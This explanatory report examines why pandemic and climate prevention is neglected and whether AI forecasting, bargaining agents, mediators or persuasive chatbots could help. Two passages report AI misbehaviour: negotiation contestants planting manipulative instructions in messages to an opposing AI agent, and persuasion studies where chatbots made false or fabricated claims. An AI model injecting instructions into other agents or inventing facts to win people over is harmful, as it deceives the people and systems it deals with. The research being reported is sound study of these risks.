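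Fossil-fuel companies and the regions that depend on them usually understand their own interests. Green argues in *Existential Politics* that carbon pricing already makes too many concessions to owners of fossil assets. She would use international tax, finance and trade rules to restrain them and to create more owners of green assets, who would defend climate policy. But her proposal would need the consent of governments that fossil-asset owners already lobby. An accurate forecast would give a coal company a reason to stop lobbying only if it showed that the company could earn more by closing its mines.

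## Why is pandemic preparedness neglected when few oppose it?

Carbon pricing has organised opponents with a lot to lose, but pandemic preparedness has almost none, since no large industry suffers when a government stores masks or pays laboratories to look for new viruses. Governments neglect it anyway. The usual explanation is *political short-termism*, the tendency of elected leaders to prefer measures that bring benefits before the next election. The benefits of preparedness often come later, and they are hard to see because, when an outbreak stops early, few people know they would otherwise have died.

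The G20 High Level Independent Panel (2021), in *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age*, said there was every likelihood of another pandemic within ten years. If that means a chance slightly better than even, the chance is about 7% in any one year and about 25% in a four-year term. A president who pays for preparedness would then have about a three in four chance of leaving office before a pandemic shows whether the money was well spent.

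### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence on this comes from floods, storms and fires. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal spending in about 3,100 US counties with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so the results don't just reflect some places flooding more often or leaning towards one party.

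Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that extra preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, which they counted as the three years before a presidential election, and the government spent about $670 million on preparedness over two cycles. They estimated that spending 1% more, or $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%, or $49 million, so each extra dollar saved more than $7 within one cycle. Because flood defences last longer than that, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year, and reached a total of about $15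 per dollar.

By these estimates, a president could gain about 37 votes by spending $1 million on relief, while spending it on preparedness could prevent $15 million of damage but would gain no votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The $15 is an average, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next dollar would save less if the government already funds the most urgent projects. The figure also covers only natural disasters, which strike somewhere in the United States every year, so it is not a reliable estimate for pandemics.

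Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations and found that timing mattered less than the theory of short-termism suggests. Preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes either, and large projects did no better than small ones. Relief spending won votes when it went to individuals as payments, but not when it funded shared work such as clearing debris, and preparedness spending rarely goes to individuals.

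### Do voters not care, or not know?

Election results can't show whether voters are indifferent to preparedness or have never heard of it, so Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 had faded from the news, found somewhat less support for extra spending, but respondents still put prevention first. They supported prevention about equally for natural disasters and public health disasters.

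Gilens and colleagues also described an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention improved the governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. Real referendums offer some support for this. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. But the sample is small, and some of the votes took place just after a disaster.

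Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had spent, while real voters seldom find out, because the news covers floods but not levees that hold. The experiment also presented only one issue, whereas a real election has dozens, so it surely exaggerates how many votes prevention would win. Healy and Malhotra's evidence is the better guide to what politicians can expect today, and the experiment is better evidence of what might happen if voters knew more.

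Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public cares as much about preparedness as about relief, while legislators typically think it cares more about relief. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, has told officials that they need not fear a backlash if the spending is not wasteful, both parties back it, and officials explain why it is necessary.

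Defence budgets show that a policy can win funding even when its successes are invisible. Gilens and colleagues point out that defence spending also prepares for uncertain threats and protects everyone at once, and the public supports it. One difference may be that contractors, the armed forces and communities with military bases argue for defence spending every year, while pandemic preparedness relies on public health officials and some charities.

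### Panic and neglect in money

Public health experts call the result a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding rises during an outbreak and falls afterwards. The record is clearest for COVID-19. The National (2021) reported that in July 2021 the G20 panel asked for $75 billion in international funding over five years, including about $10 billion a year for a new global fund. Including what countries needed to spend at home, the panel estimated that at least $34 billion a year in extra public money was required.

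| Request | Amount sought | Amount obtained |
|---|---|---|
| New fund for pandemic preparedness | About $10 billion a year | $1.4 billion in grants, in total, by February 2026 |
| Pledges to that fund, 2024 drive | $2 billion | $982 million at the main pledging event |
| World Health Organization budget, 2026–27 | $5.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Global Fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, 2026–28 | $18 billion | $12.64 billion |

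The new fund, called the Pandemic Fund, began in 2022. At the rate the panel wanted, it would have received about $36 billion by February 2026. Its grants amount to about 4% of that. Countries applied for more than six times the money available, according to the Pandemic Fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026). The report also credits the grants with drawing in over $10 billion from governments and other funders, who might have spent some of that anyway.

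The last row of the table covers diseases that already affect millions of people. The Global Fund (2026) also fell well short of its target, but donors gave it about nine times what the Pandemic Fund has awarded since it began.

In November 2025 the G20 High Level Independent Panel found the world still "dangerously underprepared", according to the National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20*. It asked for at least $15 billion a year, the same sum it had requested four years earlier. In *Closing the Deal* (2025), the panel also called for each country to spend 0.1% to 0.2% of its national income on preparedness.

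Some researchers dispute the estimates, including those at REPPARE, a University of Leeds project, in *Closing the Deal?* (2026). If the panel has overstated the need, some of what it calls neglect is a sensible refusal to pay. But even if the true international need were a tenth of $15 billion, it would still be several times what the Pandemic Fund grants in a year.

### The United States leaves the WHO

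On the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that coordinates the response to outbreaks. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reports that the country had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, around 18% of the agency's funding. The United States left without paying the $260 million or more that the WHO says it owes, and American officials deny that the law required them to pay first.

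In this case, preparedness did have an opponent, or at least the WHO did. Trump accused it of mishandling COVID-19, resisting reform and bowing to political pressure from member states. Some of the criticism is fair. The agency at one point advised people against wearing masks, and took until 2024 to correct its claim that the virus was not airborne. But by leaving, the United States also lost access to other countries' data on new outbreaks, and officials admitted they had not yet worked out how to replace it.

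Their substitute is a set of direct arrangements with roughly 60 countries. Bloomberg's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* suggests these could also be used to bypass the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025 without its annex on sharing pathogens.

The WHO has cut its 2026–27 budget by 21% and lost about a quarter of its staff, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). In May 2025, China promised the agency $500 million over five years, but 林, who writes for a Taiwanese news site, reports that no record of any payment had surfaced by October 2026.

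The United States still funds global health. It pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund, and in July 2026 it released $600 million for the vaccine alliance Gavi but cut the WHO off from that funding (Dominican Republic Post, *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding*, 2026). In September, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) described a plan to end US funding of the Pan American Health Organization, which tracks outbreaks across the Americas. At home, the government cancelled a group of mRNA vaccine projects in 2025.

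### Windows that open after a crisis

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments tend to act on a neglected problem when officials come to see it as urgent, a workable proposal already exists, and the political mood favours action. He called such a moment a *policy window*. Windows close quickly, so people who start drafting a proposal after a crisis are often too late.

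The World Bank's board approved the Pandemic Fund on 30 June 2022, less than a year after a G20 panel had proposed it, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a week. Creating the fund cost governments little, and it did not require any of them to contribute every year.

A much larger American plan missed the same window. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and earlier warning of outbreaks. The proposal was ready and the problem was plainly urgent, but Congress never provided most of the money.

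Policy windows also lead governments to prepare for the last disaster rather than the next one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government spent heavily on grants for fire departments, mainly to prepare for terrorism. Healy and Malhotra found that its other spending on preparedness fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans.

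### What AI could change

AI would probably help most during the limited time when the public is paying attention. Suppose that attention lasts 18 months, a bill takes 10 months to draft, and Congress needs 12 months to pass it. The bill would be four months too late. If AI cut the drafting to one month, the bill would pass with five months to spare. Faster drafting could matter for measures nobody has worked out in detail, but it would not have saved the American plan of 2021, which was already written.

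An adviser might have done more by changing what the White House asked for. Money that needs a new vote every year depends on attention that will not last, so a good plan would use that attention while it lasts to secure funding that continues afterward. The G20 panel proposed one such arrangement in 2025, in which richer countries would set aside 0.5% to 1% of their security and defence budgets for pandemics. A country that spends $100 billion a year on defence would set aside $500 million to $1 billion. Its defence ministry would have to agree, a kind of political problem that preparedness had so far avoided.

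Better forecasts might create an opportunity to act before the disaster. A leader who can shrug off a 7% annual risk would find it harder to ignore a reliable warning that the next two years were especially dangerous. But pandemics are rare and begin with chance events, so even a superhuman forecaster would have little data for learning to predict when they will start. Spotting an outbreak a few weeks sooner is more realistic. That would save lives, but it wouldn't make anyone prepare years ahead.

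AI could also estimate the harm that preparedness has already prevented, which would make its successes easier to see. Some experiments suggest that this kind of information can build support. Weller and Jamieson (2023), in *Correcting Myopia*, gave more than 3,400 people evidence that public health preparedness is effective, and support rose even among those who had thought such programmes useless. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that living through a disaster did not make people more willing to pay for preparedness, but telling them what a flood dam would cost and how much damage it would prevent did affect their support. Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses can build support without asking people to judge predictions about future ones, so a report on last year's outbreaks may persuade more people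 than a forecast.

People would still have to believe the estimates. Nobody can observe a pandemic that was prevented, and a government has a reason to exaggerate how many people it saved. Canadians could verify their carbon rebates on their bank statements, and even that did little to increase support for the carbon tax.

If legislators neglect preparedness because they misread their voters, an AI adviser could easily correct the mistake by informing them about public opinion rather than about pandemics. However, legislators already employ pollsters, and voters can support prevention in a survey without letting it decide their vote.

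Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that governments could also give people tangible benefits. A government could post test kits and good masks to every household or put air filters in classrooms, much as Washington State used carbon revenue to fund free public transport for young people. It is unclear whether this would win votes, because Healy and Malhotra's estimate of the effect of preparedness money paid directly to individuals is too imprecise.

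## Could AI design deals that compensate the losers?

Posting masks to every household would be a small example of a more general remedy, paying the people whose consent a measure needs. If prevention creates a net gain, some division of that gain leaves everyone better off. Suppose closing a coal plant is worth €100 million to the public and costs its owner €60 million. Any payment between those figures benefits both sides, and €80 million would leave each €20 million ahead. An AI that could find such payments and combine them into integrative deals across many issues might turn losers into supporters.

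Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argues that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has which rights, the parties will agree on the outcome with the largest total gain. If the owner has a right to run the plant, the neighbours pay him to close it. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, he would have to pay them more than €100 million to stay open, so he closes. The plant closes either way, and the law determines only whether the owner is paid. Economists call this the Coase theorem, though Coase stressed that real bargaining is expensive.

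### Cheap bargaining between AI agents

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove most of that expense. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. He imagines that everyone has an AI delegate that knows their preferences. A delivery truck's agent would see a higher price for driving past the home of a child with asthma, and would either pay or take another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name their price. People who each stand to lose a lot already organise, so cheap agents should most help the larger number who each stand to gain a little.

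Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make a more cautious version of the argument for digital markets. AI agents can compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, which could make some previously theoretical market designs practical. But they warn that the results may still be poor when deals affect outsiders or when one side knows more than the other. Preventing catastrophes usually involves both problems. An agent also has to know what its client wants. In their example, a home seller cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer may weigh dozens of things. A government negotiating a treaty is more like the buyer, and its ministries also disagree with each other.

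Krier concedes that his system would not deal with catastrophic risks. Someone who intends to release a pathogen is not looking for a bargain, so Krier leaves stopping them to the state. But closing coal plants, sharing virus samples and limiting arsenals all involve parties who do bargain, so the concession is narrower than it seems. A bigger difficulty is that Krier also relies on the state to enforce contracts and assign initial rights, and no state does this for countries. He suggests that agents might one day help with disputes between states, but he doesn't explain who would enforce the results.

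### What each side keeps to itself

Free bargaining can also fail because of private information. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to them. They showed that if the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens unless an outsider adds money.

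Suppose the government's value for closing a plant, v, and the owner's loss, c, are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Closing is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c, which is half the time, and the average gain would be 1/6 if the plant closed in all those cases. The best voluntary scheme closes it only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Writing d for v − c, the average gain is then

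∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64

That is 84% of the possible 1/6. The plant closes 28% of the time instead of 50%.

A simple procedure can reach this limit. Each side writes down a price, and if the government's offer is at least as high as the owner's demand, the plant closes and the government pays the midpoint. The government's best strategy is to offer 2v/3 + 1/12, and the owner's is to demand 2c/3 + 1/4. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the government offers about 0.48 and the owner demands about 0.58, so the plant stays open and they miss a gain of 0.1 because each was trying to get a better price.

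A neutral AI mediator that heard both valuations in confidence could not fix this, because either side could lie to it, and the theorem covers mediators too. To make honesty the best choice for both sides in every case, the mediator would have to charge the government 0.5 and pay the owner 0.6, and someone else would have to supply the missing 0.1. The subsidy would average 1/6, as much as the deals are worth.

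A mediator is more useful if it has its own evidence. If an AI could show from accounts and satellite images that the owner's loss was at most 0.4 and the government's value at least 0.5, both would always accept a price of 0.45. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) suggests letting a sealed AI system read both sides' confidential data and release only an agreed answer, such as whether a deal is possible. Both sides would have to trust the system, and either could give it doctored records, though doctoring a company's accounts is harder than bluffing about a price.

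Private information does modest harm when there are two parties, because it prevents only deals with small gains. In the example, the plant always closes when the benefit exceeds the loss by more than 1/4. If the gains from a preventive measure are as large as its supporters believe, bluffing between two parties should seldom stop it.

### Deals that need everyone's consent

Compensating the losers is much harder when many parties must agree. Suppose a measure works only if 100 owners all close their plants. Each would lose between nothing and €1 million, and only the owner knows how much. The measure is worth €70 million, while the losses will almost certainly total around €50 million. But one claim among 100 hardly affects the outcome, so each owner has reason to claim nearly €1 million, and the claims total nearly €100 million. If the government instead offers everyone €700,000, each owner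 has a 70% chance of accepting. Two owners would both accept 49% of the time, but the chance that all 100 accept is effectively zero.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved a general version of this in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. As the number of parties with a veto grows, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero, even if everyone is almost sure that the measure is worthwhile. To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club whose members privately enter the least they would accept and all receive a common price. He says this makes honesty the best policy, but if every member has to be satisfied, the member who demands the most sets the price. He also proposes taxing people on the price they claim and making those who block a project repay the losses they cause. A city could impose such rules on its residents, but a treaty body can't impose them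 on a country that hasn't agreed to them.

Compensating the losers is easier if a measure doesn't need everyone to take part. Germany used auctions to close hard-coal power stations, with owners naming the compensation they wanted. In the first round, in 2020, the government accepted the bids that cut emissions most cheaply. It paid €317 million to retire 4.8 gigawatts, at an average of about 40% of the maximum price per megawatt. Owners were bidding against each other and knew that the law would later shut remaining plants without compensation. An AI could help design such an auction, but the threat of closure without compensation came from parliament.

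### Promises that someone can break later

Compensation often has to continue for years, and a later government may stop it. Suppose closing a mine costs a region €100 million a year for ten years and benefits the rest of the country by €130 million a year. The government offers the region €120 million a year. After four years there is an election, and the region thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner will cancel the payments. It expects to receive 4 × 120 + 6 × 60 = €840 million for a loss of €1 billion, so it refuses. To make up for the risk, the government would have to promise about €143 million a year, which is more than the rest of the country gains from the closure.

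Daron Acemoglu examined this commitment problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). Private parties can rely on courts to enforce their agreements, but nobody can force those who hold political power to keep their promises. If a group gives up its power in return for money, it can no longer punish anyone for stopping the payments. If it keeps its power, it can take the money and then ask for more. Either way, a deal that would benefit everyone can fail even though both sides fully understand it.

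Krier accepts that this is a "tricky challenge". He proposes making bargains public and automating audits of governments, so that breaking a promise would be more politically damaging. That might deter governments from quietly diverting funds, but it would do less to stop a party that campaigns openly on ending the payments. Canada's opposition, for example, campaigned on ending the carbon charge that funded household rebates.

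An AI adviser could suggest that the government pay earlier, by putting €1 billion in a trust that the region controls. That is less than the €1.3 billion the closure is worth. The finance ministry would have to borrow the money, and the region might later lobby to reopen the mine, so the deal would also have to require someone to seal the mine.

James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that commitment problems can even lead to war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Country A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. But if B is arming so quickly that A's chance of winning will fall to 30% next year, B will then refuse to give A more than 40. Unless B can bind itself now to keep giving A at least 50, A does better by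 attacking. Perfect forecasts of the military balance would make A more certain that it should attack. An AI could help by detecting violations sooner. Whether AI systems could enforce promises themselves is a harder question that goes beyond advice.

### Things that people refuse to sell

Some people regard an offer of money as an insult. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinians. The deals required them to give up something many considered sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who held it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

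An AI trained on economic bargaining might mistakenly recommend larger payments. A better one could identify which gestures each side would value, but the other side's leaders would still have to make those gestures and survive the reaction at home.

### What AI mediators and negotiators have done so far

The best-known test of AI as a mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). People in small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as the voting age. One language model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the statement with the best predicted rankings, criticised it, and received a revised one.

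Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The study involved more than 5,700 people, so these effects are probably real. However, the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and the system did not check facts. More importantly for prevention, participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. A coal region and a finance ministry could endorse the same paragraph about a fair transition and still disagree about who pays.

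People may also resist such a mediator. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were randomly assigned to read about discussions run by AI or by humans. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected worse discussions. The survey measured expectations, and people who had used a good AI mediator might feel differently.

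Negotiation experiments come closer to real deals. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents that asked questions and expressed gratitude reached more deals, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants tried to manipulate the other side's AI by planting instructions in their messages, and some concealed information strategically. Private information therefore remains a problem even with capable agents, because their clients may want them to hide it.

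In 2026, Anthropic reported on Project Deal, in which AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel runs that used models of different strength, people with the stronger model got better terms, and those with the weaker one generally did not notice. The experiment shows that AI agents can complete real sales between willing people who work for the same company. These sales did not require anyone to trust a ten-year promise, and no third party could veto them.

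### Viruses in return for vaccines

Governments are now attempting a bargain that faces all of these limits. When WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, they left its central bargain to an annex on *pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, or PABS. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

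Article 12 of the agreement, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces in full, already sets some terms for a pandemic emergency. Under legally binding contracts with the WHO, each participating manufacturer would give it rapid access to a target of 20% of the manufacturer's output as it is produced. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its output and make the rest of the 20% available at affordable prices.

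| Party | Gives | Gets | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that finds a pathogen | Samples and sequences within days | A share of vaccines, tests and treatments | Has nothing left to withhold once it has shared |
| Manufacturer that signs | A target of 20% of output in a pandemic | Access to samples and sequences | May be able to get the sequences elsewhere |
| Government with a large drug industry | Support for binding contracts | Earlier warning and faster vaccines | Fears discouraging research |

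Talks on the annex began in July 2025 and were due to finish before the May 2026 World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting of member states, but they were still far from complete. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026) counted 450 pairs of brackets, which mark text that governments have not agreed on, in a 17-page draft dated 29 April. Governments still disagreed about which benefits companies owed, when the obligations would begin and even which materials the system covered.

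The main dispute was over the link between access and benefits. Most developing countries wanted companies to sign standard contracts before receiving any data. Several European countries with large drug industries replied that compulsory benefit-sharing would stifle research, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Talks Extended*. The European Union informally proposed a hybrid system with one open route to the data and one closed route that carried obligations. Developing countries saw the open route as a way for companies to opt out.

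Their insistence on contracts makes sense as a response to a commitment problem. A country that shares a virus has no leverage months later, when a vaccine exists. In the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought up most of the early doses. A contract signed beforehand would bind the company, but it might not bind the government of the country where the factory is. India restricted vaccine exports in 2021 when its own epidemic worsened. Article 12 asks for an annex that makes exports easier, but a frightened government could still block them.

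The problem with the companies is that each can refuse to sign. Suppose a firm can make 100 million doses at $4 each and sell them for $10, for a profit of $600 million. If it donates 10 million doses and sells another 10 million at cost, its profit falls to $440 million. It will sign only if access through the WHO is worth at least $160 million more than what it can get elsewhere. That is unlikely if another laboratory has posted the pathogen's sequence on an open database. The United States is also making separate arrangements with other countries, which would leave the WHO system with less to offer.

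African governments responded in July 2026 with a federated model. Pathogen data would stay on servers that countries or regions control, and users could analyse it there after accepting the contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, quotes the proposal's principle that "Custody is never surrendered. Access is granted, the resource is not." Control over the data is partly a matter of sovereignty, so offering more vaccines might not persuade these governments to give it up. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that most developing-country blocs united behind binding contracts in September. The EU's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach".

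The EU has partly accepted that companies should share products in international health emergencies short of a pandemic, such as an Ebola outbreak, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. Negotiators reported significant progress and planned further rounds in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They aim to finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2027. The Pandemic Agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications, as PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) explains.

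Colombia has proposed voting on disputed points once a majority agrees. That could produce a text, and developing countries could probably supply 60 ratifications by themselves. But manufacturers' home governments could stay out, and the companies would still have little reason to sign.

Critics say the federated model would slow research, while its supporters cite a European genome network that they say answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. An AI could build a prototype and measure the delay. It could also trace which sequences contributed to a vaccine, making it harder for a company to deny using them, and search for combinations of doses, licences, payments and technical help that each bloc values more than what it gives up. If both sides trusted the AI, it could tell them confidentially whether their real limits overlapped.

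Getting around the holdouts may not require AI. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that works on access to medicines, has proposed separating benefits from access, so that governments would let a company register or sell pandemic products only if it had a contract with the WHO, wherever it got the sequence. Refusing to sign would then cost the firm in the example its $600 million profit in every country that adopted the rule, giving it a strong reason to sign. The rule would need to cover the largest markets to work well, and these include the EU, whose governments have been the most reluctant to impose obligations on manufacturers.

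## Could AI persuade people to accept prevention?

The rule that would tie drug companies' sales to WHO contracts needs the consent of governments that have resisted similar obligations. Bargaining would offer those governments something in return for agreeing. Persuasion would instead try to reduce the resistance itself by winning over voters or politicians, and recent AI systems have proved very good at persuading people in conversation.

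Most of the experiments follow the same design. A person rates an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, discusses it by text with an AI that researchers have told to argue for one side, and then rates it again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups, in points on the scale.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments that used a version of this design during real election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway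 voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the larger effect was about four times that of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, which may explain the smaller effects there. If so, opinions on an obscure measure such as DNA screening should be easier to change than opinions on a carbon tax. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with 4,829 participants, found that AI-written messages changed readers' attitudes even on a carbon tax, among other policies.

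### Chatbots against champion debaters

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers matched 6,923 British participants with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. In most of the study, the conversations were on ten British policy questions and lasted about 14 minutes.

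The human persuaders had strong incentives to win. Some were selected through a four-round tournament of 1,154 people. Others were competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers from a fundraising company also took part.

| Persuader | Number | Average shift in opinion, in points |
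|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | | About 10 |
| AI without limits | | 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. No individual debater, canvasser or tournament winner beat the AI's average by more than chance could explain.

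The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be chance. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

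### What persuasion costs in accuracy

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It had 19 models argue about 707 issues with nearly 77,000 British adults, under different instructions such as to tell stories or appeal to the person's values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible.

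The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. If that pattern holds, a much more capable AI would be somewhat more persuasive than today's, but not irresistible.

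The same techniques made the chatbots less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share fell to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature would shift people's views by 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be false. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, suspects that a model pushed for more facts runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones.

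In the debater study, participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. In the 2025 study, a model instructed to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign for prevention could therefore use only checked facts and lose little persuasive power, as long as it had enough of them. There are plenty about vaccines and carbon emissions but far fewer about whether nuclear deterrence works, so a chatbot arguing either side of that question would be more likely to pad its case with false claims.

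### How long it lasts

In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of one chatbot's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

Much less of the effect remained after several months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the debater study, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, a difference that could be chance.

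Persuasion that fades could still help win a referendum, which needs people's support on one day, but a carbon price needs support for decades, through several elections and at least one period of high fuel prices. Regular conversations with a chatbot might keep an opinion from fading, but nobody has tested this.

### Which doubts survive

In 2025, before most of these results, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They made the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will change society over decades rather than years.

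By mid-2026, skilled humans could not match AI in a written argument, although the essay could be read as saying they would. Stafford's claim in *Language models are persuasive* held up better: language models have no superhuman skill at persuasion and simply make ordinary conversation available on a huge scale. The slowed-down AI did no better than coached debaters, which supports his point about skill, though chatbots don't have to slow down in ordinary use.

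The prediction has not been refuted, because it was about persuading people to act against their own interests. In the same 2026 study, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or one of 18 canvassers ask them to donate it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the effect on a new donation had disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people give to charity voluntarily, so such tests are weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to accept real harm to themselves.

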